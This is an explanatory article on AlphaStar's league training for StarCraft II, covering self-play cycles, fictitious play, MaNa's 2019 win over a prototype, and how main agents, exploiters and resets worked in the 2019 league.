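# Exploiter agents and league training in AlphaStar

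## StarCraft II, self-play and why strategies go in circles

DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory, built AlphaStar, a computer program that plays the strategy video game StarCraft II. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, October 2019) reported that AlphaStar had reached Grandmaster, the top league of human players, with a rating above 99.8% of the ranked players on the game's official server. DeepMind trained it in a "league", a growing population of programs that play StarCraft against one another. Nine of the twelve learning programs were exploiters, whose job was to find weaknesses in the others so that the three main agents could learn to overcome them. It is easier to see why DeepMind devoted three quarters of its training machines to players that would never face a human with some knowledge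 of the game and of a problem with learning by self-play that also appears in rock-paper-scissors.

### A one-on-one game

StarCraft II, made by Blizzard Entertainment, is played in real time, with both players giving orders continuously instead of taking turns. Competitive matches are usually between two players, who each pick one of three races. The Terrans are human soldiers with machines, the Protoss are technologically advanced aliens, and the Zerg are a swarm of insect-like creatures. Each race has its own units and buildings, so a plan that works against one may be useless against another.

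A player begins with a small base and a few workers. The workers gather minerals and vespene gas, which the player spends on more workers, on buildings that produce fighting units, and on research that unlocks stronger units step by step. A player who loses every building loses the game. Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) wrote in *StarCraft II*, the paper with which DeepMind and Blizzard opened the game to AI researchers, that a game can last from a few minutes to an hour and that an early choice of building may show its consequences only much later, when the armies meet. Players call managing the economy "macro" and controlling individual units "micro".

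Much of the strategy lies in deciding what to spend resources on and when. Workers eventually gather more than was spent on them, but a player who invests in them has few soldiers in the meantime. An opponent can punish this with a rush, an attack in the first minutes. In an all-in, the attacker commits so much that a failed attack practically loses the game. A Protoss player may, for instance, build Photon Cannons, normally defensive towers, right beside the enemy's base. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the January announcement of the program's first version, early agents favoured such "cheesy" openings, and later ones dropped them for plans that relied on a stronger economy.

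Players also cannot see everything their opponent is doing. A "fog of war" covers the map except around their own units and buildings, so they have to send units to scout, and what a scout sees may be out of date a minute later. Players therefore commit resources to a plan before they know their opponent's.

A player can defend against a rush with few resources by building a wall. Blizzard's glossary of the game defines a wall-in as the use of structures to block all or most of a chokepoint, such as a ramp or narrow passage. A Terran player typically closes the ramp to the base with supply depots, which can be lowered into the ground to let friendly units pass. The wall keeps out Zerglings, the small, fast close-combat fighters of the Zerg. Writing about the original StarCraft in *Implementing a Wall-In Building Placement in StarCraft with Declarative Programming*, Čertický (2013) called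 walling a vital part of a player's skill set for surviving early aggression and noted that the bots of the time lacked it. Walling is hard to learn by trial and error, because a wall with a gap in the wrong place gives little protection, and even a perfect wall brings no benefit in a game without a rush.

If both players survive the opening, they expand to more bases and gather enough resources to build the advanced units at the end of the technology tree. Late-game armies are large, and their composition matters a great deal because units counter one another. DeepMind's second post titled *AlphaStar* (October 2019) gives an example with three Protoss units. Immortals, which are walkers with heavy guns, do great damage to Stalkers but cannot hit air units. Void Rays fly, so they easily beat Immortals, and Stalkers can shoot upwards and do well against Void Rays. Strategies form a similar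 cycle. A rush beats a player who invests greedily in workers, a solid early defence beats the rush, and the greedy player soon outgrows one who spent resources on a defence that wasn't needed.

AlphaStar plays using a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on 139 million adjustable numbers called weights. At each step the network receives a list of up to 512 units and buildings with their properties, together with a coarse map, and combines these with a memory of the game so far. It then issues one action, which specifies what to do, with which units, where, and how long to wait before looking again. Vinyals and colleagues counted about 10^26 possible choices at each step. To keep the contest comparable with human play, DeepMind made the program work through a movable camera view and allowed it at most 22 non-duplicate actions in any five seconds. That comes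 to 264 a minute, though the game's own counter may register one such action as up to three. On average the program waited about 370 milliseconds between looks, and about another 110 milliseconds passed before its action took effect. Each race has its own network, which began by imitating human games and then improved by playing.

### Self-play and its circle

The agent, a program that acts in an environment, improves by reinforcement learning. After each batch of games, the training procedure adjusts the agent's weights to make actions that led to wins more likely and actions that led to losses less likely. This takes far more games than people could supply. The oldest solution is self-play, in which the agent plays against itself. IBM's backgammon program TD-Gammon learned this way in 1992, as did DeepMind's AlphaZero in chess, shogi and Go.

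In game theory terms, a learner that trains against a fixed opponent is looking for a best response. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2024) gives the standard definition: the best response to a strategy b is the strategy a that maximizes u(a, b), the average payoff of a against b. Self-play amounts to a chain of approximate best responses, each to the strategy that the agent has just learned. The agent keeps improving along this chain if a version that beats its predecessor also beats all earlier versions. Games with this property are transitive. In a non-transitive game, there are strategies a, b and c such that a beats b and b beats c, but a does not beat c.

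Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest example of self-play going in circles. Suppose an agent starts out always playing rock and trains against a copy of itself. Rock only ties against rock, while paper wins every game, so the agent learns to play paper. It then learns scissors against a copy that plays paper, and rock against a copy that plays scissors. After three rounds of training the agent is back where it began, although in each round it learned to beat its opponent in every game. Someone who tracked only the win rate against the latest opponent would see steady success and miss the cycle.

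Researchers call this failure forgetting. The paper agent could beat the rock agent, but its successor, the scissors agent, loses to rock every time. DeepMind describes such a learner as "chasing its tail". Each StarCraft strategy requires skill, so an agent can lose skills as well as change its preferences. If its opponents all stop building Void Rays, the agent gets no more practice against that unit, and further training can overwrite what it knew. DeepMind's researchers also described a vicious circle in the agent's own play. Some strategies are easier to improve than others, so plain reinforcement learning concentrates on those. The agent then plays the neglected strategies less well, which makes them look even worse.

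Rock-paper-scissors cycles are common even in a game as rich as StarCraft, at least among specialists. Among the nearly 900 saved players of the 2019 league, Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3,000,000 cycles in which each player beat the next at least 70% of the time and at least one of the three was an exploiter. Only about 200 cycles consisted solely of main agents, so an agent that trains against everybody can mostly avoid them.

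### Equilibrium, exploitability and ratings

A player can escape the circle in rock-paper-scissors by choosing each move at random a third of the time. No opponent can then come out ahead on average. If both players do this, they are in a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which each is a best response to the rest, so no player gains by changing alone. Rock-paper-scissors is also a two-player zero-sum game, meaning that one side wins exactly what the other loses. In such games, an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least the value of the game on average against any opponent, and in rock-paper-scissors that value is zero.

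Exploitability measures how far a strategy is from this ideal. Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, define it as the average payoff that a best response earns against the strategy. Always playing rock has an exploitability of 1, because paper wins every game. Playing rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each has an exploitability of 0.25, because paper wins half the games and loses a quarter. Playing each move a third of the time has an exploitability of zero.

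Nobody can compute this number in StarCraft, because there are far too many possible ways to play against a given agent to find the best one. Researchers can instead train an opponent against the agent and measure how often it wins, which gives a lower bound. An opponent that wins often shows that the agent has a weakness, but a low win rate could mean either that the agent is sound or that the search was poor.

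Exploitability differs from strength as players usually measure it. Statisticians fit Elo ratings to match results so that the difference between two players' ratings predicts who wins. In AlphaStar's league, a lead of d points meant a winning chance of about 1/(1 + e^(−d/400)), which is 73% for a lead of 400. DeepMind fixed the scale by giving the game's built-in "Elite" bot a rating of zero. Blizzard's server, Battle.net, gives each human player a match-making rating (MMR) and uses it to pair opponents of similar strength. Under Blizzard's model, a lead of about 570 points means an 84% chance of winning, and players' MMR decides which of seven leagues, from Bronze to Grandmaster, they belong to. Neither rating can represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. In rock-paper-scissors, three players who each always play a different move end up with equal ratings, and so does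 a fourth who mixes the moves evenly, though only the fourth has no weakness.

### Fictitious play

In 1951, the mathematician George Brown proposed fictitious play, a method by which a learner might arrive at the even mixture without knowing it in advance. Each player tallies everything the opponent has done and plays the best response to the whole tally. The method differs from self-play only in how much of the opponent's past play it takes into account.

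The table shows two players using this rule in rock-paper-scissors. Both open with rock, and when two moves score equally well, each player repeats their last move. They therefore always make the same move, and the table needs only one tally. After round 4, the tally is one rock and three papers. Scissors would have won three of those games and lost one, for a net gain of 2, or 0.50 per game. Rock and paper would both have scored less, so both players switch to scissors in round 5.

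| Rounds | Move in these rounds | Tally so far (rock / paper / scissors) | Best response to the tally | Its gain per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | 1 / 0 / 0 | paper | 1.00 |
| 2–4 | paper | 1 / 3 / 0 | scissors | 0.50 |
| 5–10 | scissors | 1 / 3 / 6 | rock | 0.30 |
| 11–19 | rock | 10 / 3 / 6 | paper | 0.21 |
| 20–31 | paper | 10 / 15 / 6 | scissors | 0.16 |
| 32–46 | scissors | 10 / 15 / 21 | rock | 0.13 |

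The players still cycle from rock to paper to scissors, in ever longer runs, but the tally settles down. Its exploitability, shown in the last column, keeps falling and reaches 0.008 after 9,964 rounds, when each move makes up close to a third of the tally.

Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the players' average play under this rule approaches equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies. Her proof covers only the average, so the latest move can still be exploited. An opponent who knew the rule would play paper from round 11 to round 19 and win nine games in a row. UCLA's lecture notes on the method, *Approximating the Solution*, recommend it for calculating a solution but advise against it as a way to play. In a game with many equilibria, the average may also never settle on one of them. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (Moon, 2026) describes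 a class of games in which it cannot settle.

The average can also take a long time to approach equilibrium. In the table's run, halving the exploitability takes about four times as many rounds, and in 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that no zero-sum game would be essentially slower than that. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, refuted this with a game of ten moves per player in which halving takes about eight times as many rounds, even though no ties occur after the first step. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, then proved that there is no limit to how slow it can be. One of their games, with 20 moves per player, needs about sixteen times as many rounds to halve the distance from equilibrium, and one with 76 moves needs about 256 times as many. Mathematicians built these games to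 be difficult, and nobody knows whether StarCraft resembles them. But a proof that the average eventually reaches equilibrium doesn't guarantee that it will get close within a laboratory's few weeks of computing time.

Brown's rule also requires a table of all strategies and their payoffs, which no one can write down for a game with thousands of decisions. In *Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games*, Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver (2015) replaced both steps with machine learning. Reinforcement learning against the opponents' average strategy finds an approximate best response, and a second model approximates the player's own average strategy by learning to imitate its past behaviour. In theory, the responses can be approximate as long as their errors shrink towards zero. A year later, Heinrich and Silver adapted the method to neural networks. In Leduc hold'em, a small poker game played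 with six cards, their agents came close to equilibrium, while common reinforcement learning methods failed to converge.

In work on AlphaStar, fictitious self-play has a slightly simpler meaning. The training procedure saves copies of the agent during training, and the agent plays against all of these past versions equally often. The rock agent always remains among the opponents, so an agent that has moved on to scissors still plays against it and loses because it has forgotten paper.

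DeepMind found that even training against an agent's past versions did not produce strong StarCraft players. One problem is that most past versions soon become too weak to teach the agent anything, so DeepMind chose opponents by how hard they were to beat. The other is that Robinson's proof assumes the learner can find a best response at every step. That is easy in rock-paper-scissors, which has only three moves. In StarCraft, Vinyals and colleagues observed, an agent that has learned to fight with ground units will at first do worse if it builds aircraft and handles them clumsily, so ordinary trial and error is very unlikely to carry it through the thousands of steps needed to use an air force well. If none of the saved copies ever attacked from the air or built cannons outside the enemy's base, an agent can beat them all and still have no defence against either strategy, and a human opponent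 may try both. A league therefore needs a way to find an agent's weaknesses before its opponents do, which playing against its own past does not provide.

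## The first league of 2018 and its defeat by MaNa

DeepMind ran an earlier league in late 2018 that had no permanent exploiters. The AlphaStar agents trained in it won all ten of their games against two professional players in December 2018. In January 2019 one of those players, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, beat a related prototype on a live broadcast by repeating one simple manoeuvre until the game turned in his favour. Both results were due in large part to how DeepMind grew that league and to its use of a different network for each game against the professionals.

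### A league that grew by branching

As in the later version, training began with a network that imitated human games. DeepMind reported in its January announcement that this supervised agent beat the built-in Elite bot 95% of the time. At each iteration, the training procedure froze existing competitors, which stayed on as opponents, and branched new ones from them. The new competitors started with their parents' skills and habits and went on learning. Some refined the parent's strategy, while others moved to new build orders and armies. Late in the run, competitors were overfilling their bases with workers or sacrificing two Oracles (flying raiders) to disrupt the opponent's economy.

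Each competitor also had its own learning objective. One might have to beat a single named rival, another a whole distribution of rivals, and a third the same distribution with an added incentive to build more of a particular unit. Oriol Vinyals, who led the project, later described a competitor that earned a reward of 1 for a win, or 2 if it won after building at least one Disruptor, a slow unit whose explosive shots can also hurt its own side. The incentive kept an unusual army in the league, so the other competitors had to know how to fight it.

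In this league, the competitor whose objective was to beat one rival most resembled a later exploiter. But DeepMind adjusted the objectives during training, and its account describes no permanent group of competitors assigned to attack the networks that would eventually play people.

The run lasted 14 days and used 16 of Google's machine-learning processors (TPUs) for each agent. The most experienced agents played up to 200 years of StarCraft. *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) reports a figure from the developers that puts this at about ten million games of ten minutes each.

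### A mixture for an agent

At the end of training, DeepMind had hundreds of networks and used game theory to decide which of them would make up AlphaStar. The competitors' win rates against one another form a payoff matrix, which can be treated as a large game of rock-paper-scissors where each move is a choice of competitor. The Nash equilibrium of this game gives every competitor a probability, and in DeepMind's run the newest competitors received most of the total. DeepMind called the resulting mixture the final AlphaStar agent and drew networks from it for the matches, never the same one twice. Synced's *GG! DeepMind Struts Its StarCraft Strength; Humans Strike Back* (2019) quotes David Silver, the project's co-lead, describing the result as "the least exploitable set of five agents out of the league".

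The equilibrium of a league is only guaranteed to protect against strategies that some member of the league has found. If a league contains only rock players and scissors players, for example, its equilibrium is to play rock every time, because nothing in the league beats rock. That strategy would lose every game to an outsider who plays paper.

The protection also applies only to the mixture as a whole. Even if a player mixes rock, paper and scissors evenly, an opponent who learns that today's pick is rock can win with paper. Similarly, an opponent who has worked out how a single network from the league plays can beat it.

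### Ten games in December

Dario "TLO" Wünsch, MaNa's colleague at the professional club Team Liquid, played first, on 12 December 2018. DeepMind had trained the league only on Protoss against Protoss, to save training time and reduce the variance of its results. Synced reported that TLO, a Zerg specialist, prepared with about a hundred games as Protoss and judged himself "not pro level" with the race, though DeepMind rated him a Grandmaster with it. AlphaStar won 5–0.

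After another week of training, AlphaStar played MaNa, a Protoss specialist, on 19 December and again won 5–0. DeepMind counted MaNa among the world's ten strongest Protoss players, but Vice's *DeepMind’s ‘StarCraft’ Victory Was as Worrying as It Was Impressive* cited a site that ranked him twelfth among Protoss players and 38th overall. The networks MaNa faced were clearly better than those TLO had played. Korzekwa calculated from DeepMind's chart that they had won 94% of their training games against TLO's opponents.

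DeepMind wrote that the matches took place without any game restrictions, which was true of the rules within each game, but all ten games were Protoss mirrors on one map, Catalyst LE, whereas the official server chooses from seven maps. AlphaStar also received the properties of every visible unit anywhere on the map, as if the camera were zoomed all the way out, while the professionals had to move a camera to see one part at a time. Irpan (2019), a machine learning researcher who used to follow professional StarCraft, pointed to a game in which MaNa built Dark Templars, which are invisible to ordinary units. The instant they came within range, AlphaStar started building Observers, the flying scouts that reveal them. Critics argued for months over how much this view, and the speed and precision of AlphaStar's unit control, had decided the results.

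Some of AlphaStar's play looked poor by professional standards. PCGamesN noted that in the games against TLO it repeatedly attacked up ramps, failed to wall off its base early and built an unusual number of Disruptors. It still won, largely because it controlled its units so well. The most striking example was the fourth game against MaNa, whose army included eight Immortals, the standard answer to Stalkers. AlphaStar had a mass of Stalkers with Blink, a short teleport. It split them into squads, attacked from three sides at once and teleported each damaged Stalker out of range until the Immortals were gone. Irpan thought AlphaStar's exceptional control let it get around the usual counter and force a win early. An agent that can do this has little incentive to learn the later stages of the game.

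### A new opponent every game

The professionals could see flaws in their opponents' play but could not exploit them. Human matches run to three or five games partly so that each side can find and use the other's weaknesses. In The Escapist's *AI Hasn’t Really Mastered StarCraft II*, the columnist Shamus Young objected that AlphaStar's line-up removed this advantage. Each network had its own strategy and played only once. A player who spotted a flaw during a game usually lost that game, and then faced a network that might not have the flaw.

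MaNa's own account fits this. He told DeepMind he had realised how much his play relied on "forcing mistakes and being able to exploit human reactions", and he had no experience of how this opponent reacted. In a public Q&A after the broadcast, he said AlphaStar's biggest advantage had been his lack of information. When he saw many production buildings and little advanced technology early in a game, he feared an all-in attack and defended too heavily, which hurt his economy. He saw only later that AlphaStar never fully committed to an attack and always kept an economy to fall back on.

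This last observation applies to the whole line-up, so the rotation did not hide everything. MaNa thought the networks approached the game somewhat similarly. They had a common ancestor and had trained against one another, so they very likely shared some habits. By his sixth game against AlphaStar, MaNa knew several of these habits.

### The live game

DeepMind kept the December results secret until 24 January 2019, when it showed the recordings on a broadcast from London and let MaNa play one more game live. His opponent was a new prototype that had to move a camera, saw only what was on the screen and could act only within that view. It had first learned by imitating human games and had then trained against the league for seven days.

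MaNa borrowed from AlphaStar by building workers for longer than professionals normally do. PCGamesN reported that the agent still took an early lead and gathered a large army, mostly of Stalkers, which set off towards MaNa's base. MaNa then loaded a couple of Immortals into a Warp Prism, a flying transport, and dropped them in the middle of AlphaStar's base. They could do some damage but could not have won the game, yet the agent turned its entire army around and marched it home. As soon as the army arrived, MaNa picked up his units and flew away, and when it set out again, he came back.

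The Escapist's *Human Ingenuity Beats AI's Machine Precision*, Young's column on the game, lists what a person would have done after seeing the trick once or twice: keep a handful of units at home, build a few defensive structures, send one or two flying units after the transport, or ignore the raid and attack MaNa's base, which was the more valuable target. AlphaStar did none of these things. MaNa had an Observer following its army, so he could see when to drop and when to leave. The commentator Dan "Artosis" Stemkoski said during the game that MaNa could gain the advantage if he kept luring the army back. AlphaStar's lead was useful only for a limited time, and each trip home used up some of it while MaNa built Immortals. When he had enough of them, he attacked and won.

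Afterwards he named a second weakness, which he called stubbornness about advancing to better units. AlphaStar kept trying to win with basic units and built almost nothing else, and in this game these were not enough.

The agent could not learn during the game to stop falling for the drop, because its weights change only during training. It did carry a memory of the game so far, and with the right training it could have used that memory to respond differently to a third drop than to the first. But it would have learned to do this only if opponents in the league had won by dropping, withdrawing and dropping again. Korzekwa points out that agents meet only the tactics that some other agent has tried, and that outsiders cannot tell whether any agent in the league had tried this one. Bringing the whole army home may well have been a good answer to the attacks that the agent did meet in training.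 DeepMind's account also mentions no competitor trained specifically to beat the prototype.

Korzekwa suggests that the agent handled the camera badly, that it had trained too little, or that AlphaStar had always had easily exploitable flaws and MaNa needed six games to find one. He leans towards the first two explanations. The prototype seemed less willing than its predecessors to split its forces, which may be because it struggled to keep track of distant parts of the map. It had also trained only about as long as the networks that played TLO.

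DeepMind's own measurements count somewhat against both explanations. They put the prototype above 7,000 MMR on the internal leaderboard, almost level with a new agent that had the full view. However, an internal rating does not reflect a flaw that no member of the league exploits, so an agent can have both a high rating and a crude weakness. TLO also said that the agents he had seen would often pull back a large part of their army to deal with a small raid. If so, the habit was older than the camera, which favours the third explanation. One game is not enough to identify the cause, and Silver declined to say whether the camera, the shorter training or something else was to blame.

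DeepMind nevertheless ended its announcement with a claim about safety. DeepMind wrote that StarCraft professionals had found it easy to beat earlier AI systems by provoking mistakes, and that league training finds the approaches that are "most reliable and least likely to go wrong". The same announcement mentions in one sentence that MaNa had beaten the prototype, which he did by provoking just such a mistake. The claim is defensible if it means the approaches least likely to go wrong against the rest of the league, since the Nash mixture selects for that. The December matches did not test the wider claim about opponents outside the league, because no professional met the same network twice. The live game did not test the mixture either, since MaNa faced a single prototype from outside it. But that prototype had trained against the whole league, and MaNa found a weakness in its play within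 a single game.

### What had changed by October 2019

Nine months later the league looked quite different. The table compares the two versions.

| | December 2018 | October 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives in the league | One for each competitor, adjusted during training | Three fixed roles: main agents, main exploiters, league exploiters |
| Races | Protoss against Protoss | All three, in every pairing |
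| What people played against | Networks from the Nash mixture, a new one each game | One network per race |
| View of the map | Everything visible at once (camera only in the prototype) | Camera |
| Maps in games against people | One | Four |
| Training | 14 days, 16 TPUs per agent | 44 days, 32 TPUs per agent |

The new league also ran without manual intervention and started only from supervised agents, whereas DeepMind had previously reused agents from past experiments. Vinyals and colleagues no longer used the Nash equilibrium to choose which agents would play, but they calculated it throughout training to check that new agents were displacing old ones.

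DeepMind's October 2019 post does not mention the loss to MaNa when it explains the exploiters. It says they were needed because fictitious self-play had failed, and it compares them to friends who help a player improve by training particular strategies against them. These friends are useful because they expose that player's flaws, even if they couldn't beat everyone else. In the 2018 league, a competitor might have played this role for a while if its objective happened to be beating the right rival, whereas the main exploiters of 2019 played it permanently.

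The change to one network per race made it more important to find flaws during training. A professional who met the new Protoss agent twice would face the same weights both times, so DeepMind could no longer rely on switching agents between games to keep a player from reusing a flaw.

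## Setting up the league: three kinds of agent, when they are copied and when they are reset

The 2019 league made the search for flaws a fixed part of training. Twelve networks learned at once, four for each race: one main agent, which would later play people; one main exploiter, which trained only to beat the main agents; and two league exploiters, which trained against every frozen copy in the league. A frozen copy is a saved version of a learner that no longer changes and serves only as an opponent. Each learner started from the supervised agent for its race, which had learned to imitate human games.

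According to Vinyals and colleagues, the three kinds of agent differ only in which opponents they train against, when the system copies them, and how likely it is to reset them to the supervised agent's weights. Each learner had the same hardware, including enough processors to run 16,000 matches at once. Over 44 days, the system made almost 900 frozen copies of the learners.

A central coordinator kept the payoff matrix of win rates and used it to arrange the learners' matches and decide on resets. Because the learners kept changing, recorded win rates could go out of date, so DeepMind used additional machines to play evaluation games that kept the matrix current.

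In outline, the procedure runs as follows. A step is one observation followed by one action.

```
league = frozen copies of the supervised agents
for each race: create 1 main agent, 1 main exploiter,
               2 league exploiters, all with supervised weights

repeat for 44 days, all twelve learners in parallel:
    play games against opponents drawn by the learner's own rule
    update the learner's weights and the payoff matrix
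    n = steps since this learner's last copy

    if main agent:
        if n >= 2 billion: add a frozen copy

    if league exploiter:
        if it beats every frozen copy in > 70% of games
           or n >= 2 billion:
            add a frozen copy
            with probability 25%: reset to supervised weights

    if main exploiter:
        if it beats all three main agents in > 70% of games
           or n >= 4 billion:
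            add a frozen copy
            reset to supervised weights
```

Each learner processed about 50,000 steps a second, so 2 billion steps took roughly 11 hours and 4 billion roughly 22. AlphaStar took one step every 370 milliseconds on average, so a ten-minute game has about 1,600 steps, and 2 billion steps are on the order of a million games.

### Main agents

A main agent has to beat every opponent. It plays the current main agents and frozen copies of all three kinds of learner, with more games against the copies that are harder for it to beat. The system copies it every 2 billion steps, regardless of how well it is playing.

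Because of these copies, a main agent that changes its strategy keeps playing against opponents that use the old one. Fictitious self-play had already used this method to counter forgetting. The copies also include main agents at every strength from beginner to current, so weaker learners can train against progressively stronger opponents.

Main agents are never reset, because the purpose of the run is to train them. By the end, each had trained for about 190 billion steps, and a reset would have discarded that training. The drawback is that a flaw learned in the first week can last until the final day if no opponent ever beats the agent by exploiting it.

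### Main exploiters

A main exploiter looks for weaknesses in the current main agents and does not otherwise have to be a good StarCraft player. In rock-paper-scissors, if a main agent plays rock too often, an exploiter that always plays paper wins more than it loses and exposes the imbalance. Paper would lose every game to an opponent who always played scissors, but the exploiter never meets one, so nothing in its training discourages it from always playing paper. The StarCraft equivalent is an all-in attack that beats the main agents but would fail against anyone who scouted it.

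Exploiters need less training because they are allowed to be fragile. They only have to learn to beat the three main agents, so they don't have to practise defending against hundreds of opponents. An exploiter that also had to be robust would spend most of its training relearning skills the main agents already have.

A main agent can often beat a fragile exploiter by attacking its weak point, and may then never repair the flaw that the exploiter found. For example, it may learn to kill an all-in exploiter's undefended workers, which beats that copy but doesn't help against a more careful opponent with the same attack.

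A main exploiter that reaches the 70% mark finishes early and is copied into the league, but one that never reaches it is still copied after 4 billion steps (22 hours), however badly it is doing. The mark applies to all three main agents together, so an exploiter with a very strong attack on the Terran agent and nothing against the Zerg agent has to train for the full 22 hours before the Terran agent can train against that attack. Main agents play frozen copies and one another, never the live exploiters, so they can learn from what an exploiter has discovered only after it is copied.

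### League exploiters

League exploiters train against frozen copies of every agent in the league, including other exploiters. Vinyals and colleagues describe their targets as "global blind spots", strategies that no player in the league can beat. Suppose no agent had learned to build detectors in time to see Dark Templars, the invisible Protoss fighters. An agent that built them quickly would then beat main agents and exploiters alike. A main exploiter might find that attack too, but it might equally settle for a trick that works only against the three current main agents and would lose to half of the old exploiters. A league exploiter would get little reward for such a trick because it also plays the old exploiters.

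League exploiters face a wider range of opponents than main exploiters, so they need more time to become good, and they get it by being reset less often. With a 25% chance of a reset at each copy, a league exploiter is copied four times on average before it is reset. If every copy comes at the deadline, that takes 8 billion steps, or nearly two days. One in ten goes through at least eight copies without a reset. The extra time lets league exploiters develop plans that depend on a strong economy and late-game units, which a main exploiter with less than a day of training would struggle to reach.

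No agent is trained specifically to beat the league exploiters. The main agents and other league exploiters play against their frozen copies, but the main exploiters train only against the main agents. Vinyals and colleagues describe this design without arguing for it, though the reason is fairly plain. Only the main agents will play humans, so computing time is better spent finding their weaknesses than those of the league exploiters. Constant pressure from a dedicated opponent would also force the league exploiters to defend against everything, turning them into six more main agents that were no longer free to commit to one odd strategy.

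The condition for an early copy becomes very strict as the league grows, because a single opponent that the exploiter doesn't beat often enough can block it. Measurement error makes it stricter still. Suppose a league exploiter truly wins 75% of its games against each of 900 copies, and the coordinator has 100 recent games for each pairing (a number chosen only for illustration). By chance alone, about 93 of the measured win rates would fall below 70%, and the exploiter would fail the test. The 2-billion-step deadline must therefore have triggered most copies of league exploiters late in the run.

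### What a reset gains and what it costs

Once an exploiter has found a winning plan, its network is tuned to that plan, which the main agents will soon learn to counter. If it kept training from the same weights, it would mostly try small variations, because switching to a different army would at first make it lose more. The same problem keeps a player who builds ground armies from ever learning to use aircraft. The supervised agent is a much better starting point for finding a different plan, because it can build every unit in the game and its play varies from game to game, as human play does.

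Vinyals and colleagues saw the effect in the units that the Protoss agents built during the run. The main agents changed their armies gradually, while the exploiters moved rapidly through different combinations. A reset does not guarantee a new strategy, though, because two exploiters that start from the same weights can find the same attack if the main agents have not yet learned to counter it. This repeats work, but it also keeps pressure on the main agents to fix the flaw.

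If every copy had been made at its deadline, there would have been about 140 resets of main exploiters and about the same number of league exploiters. There are twice as many league exploiters and they are copied twice as often, which offsets their lower chance of being reset at each copy.

The drawback of resetting an exploiter is that it then has a large gap to close. The supervised agents averaged 3,699 MMR on Battle.net, against about 6,050 for the final main agents. Under Blizzard's rating model, a player who trails by that much would win fewer than one game in 10,000. That estimate is little more than a guess over so wide a gap, but the gap still makes learning difficult. An exploiter learns from the results of its games, and if it always loses, those results can't show which of its actions were better than others.

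DeepMind let a main exploiter practise on older copies of the main agents while it won fewer than 20% of its games against the current ones, so that it could work its way up through opponents of roughly its own strength. This practice takes up a growing share of the exploiter's time, because the main agents keep improving while the deadline stays at 4 billion steps. When an exploiter fails in the sixth week, it is hard to tell whether the main agent has become difficult to exploit or the exploiter ran out of time before catching up.

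The slow climb after a reset is a bigger problem for a developer with less computing power. *TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) describes how a team at Tencent, the Chinese technology company, first tried and failed to follow DeepMind's league faithfully. Their learners processed data at a thirtieth of AlphaStar's speed, so 4 billion steps would take almost four weeks. The slow climb may not have been the only reason for the failure, but at that speed an exploiter could plausibly spend all its time between resets catching up.

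### One exploiter from reset to correction

In the following example, the coordinator has just reset a Protoss main exploiter some weeks into the run. The numbers are invented to fit the rules.

| Steps since reset (illustrative) | Win rate against the Protoss / Terran / Zerg main agent | What the exploiter is doing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 1% / below 1% / below 1% | Loses to the current main agents and practises on their early copies |
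| 1.5 billion | 8% / 12% / 5% | Beats copies from the first weeks, most often by building Photon Cannons beside the enemy base |
| 2.3 billion | 26% / 38% / 21% | Passes the 20% mark against all three and turns to the current main agents |
| 3.0 billion | 74% / 83% / 71% | Beats all three in more than 70% of games |

Seventeen hours after the reset, the coordinator adds a frozen copy of the exploiter to the league and resets the live exploiter to the supervised weights. Until then, the main agents have not trained on any games against the cannons, so they have not benefited from the exploiter.

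Now the copy is among their possible opponents. The Terran agent wins only 17% of its games against the copy, and the rule for drawing opponents picks hard-to-beat ones more often. The Terran agent also reserves 15% of its games partly for old main exploiters that still defeat it. If the new copy receives 5% of the Terran agent's games, then 800 of its 16,000 simultaneous matches are cannon rushes, where previously there were practically none.

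The Terran agent starts sending workers out early to find cannons under construction and attack them before they are finished. After another half a billion steps, about three hours, it wins 45% of these games, and after 1.5 billion steps it wins 85%. As its win rate rises, the coordinator gives it fewer of these games. The next frozen copy of the Terran agent includes the defence. The exploiter's copy stays in the league permanently, so if the Terran agent later neglects the defence, its win rate against the copy drops and the coordinator gives it more cannon games again.

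The live exploiter has been reset and is training again from its starting point. It may try cannons again, since they work well against the early copies, but they fail once it reaches recent main agents. If the Terran agent has learned only to check the corner where the first exploiter built, the live exploiter can win by building in another corner, and the cycle repeats. If the defence is general, the exploiter has to find a different attack.

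An exploiter that won 85% of its games against the Zerg agent, but only 40% against the Protoss agent and 12% against the Terran, would train for 4 billion steps and then enter the league like the other. The Zerg agent would learn just as much from it, but five or six hours later.

### Where the published versions of the rules differ

The rules above come from the text of the paper, which refers readers to a separate pseudocode file for the details. People who built a working league had to implement one or the other, and their versions differ slightly from the text.

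*An Introduction of mini-AlphaStar* (2021) describes a scaled-down version of the program based on both the AlphaStar paper and DeepMind's pseudocode. It copies all three kinds of agent under the same rule, when the win rate exceeds 70% or after about 4 billion steps. A main exploiter goes back to playing older copies when its win rate falls below 10%. The AlphaStar paper's text sets that threshold at 20% and gives the 4-billion-step deadline only for main exploiters, so the 10% threshold and the longer deadline for the other agents very likely come from the pseudocode.

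DI-engine, an open-source toolkit for reinforcement learning, contains two versions of the copying rule. The comments in its *Source code for ding.league.starcraft_player* repeat the paper's figures of 2 billion steps for main agents and league exploiters and 4 billion for main exploiters. The test that decides when to copy is in *Source code for ding.league.player* and works differently. It divides training into phases. No learner can be copied during the first phase. During the second, a learner can be copied once its lowest win rate against the relevant opponents exceeds the threshold, and after two phases it is copied automatically. The test also applies to main agents, so a main agent that is beating every frozen copy may be copied early, which the paper does not provide for.

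| Rule | Vinyals and colleagues (text) | *An Introduction of mini-AlphaStar* | DI-engine (code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest copy of a main agent | 2 billion steps | When its win rate exceeds 70% | One phase, if it beats every frozen copy often enough |
| Deadline for main agents and league exploiters | 2 billion steps | About 4 billion steps | Two phases |
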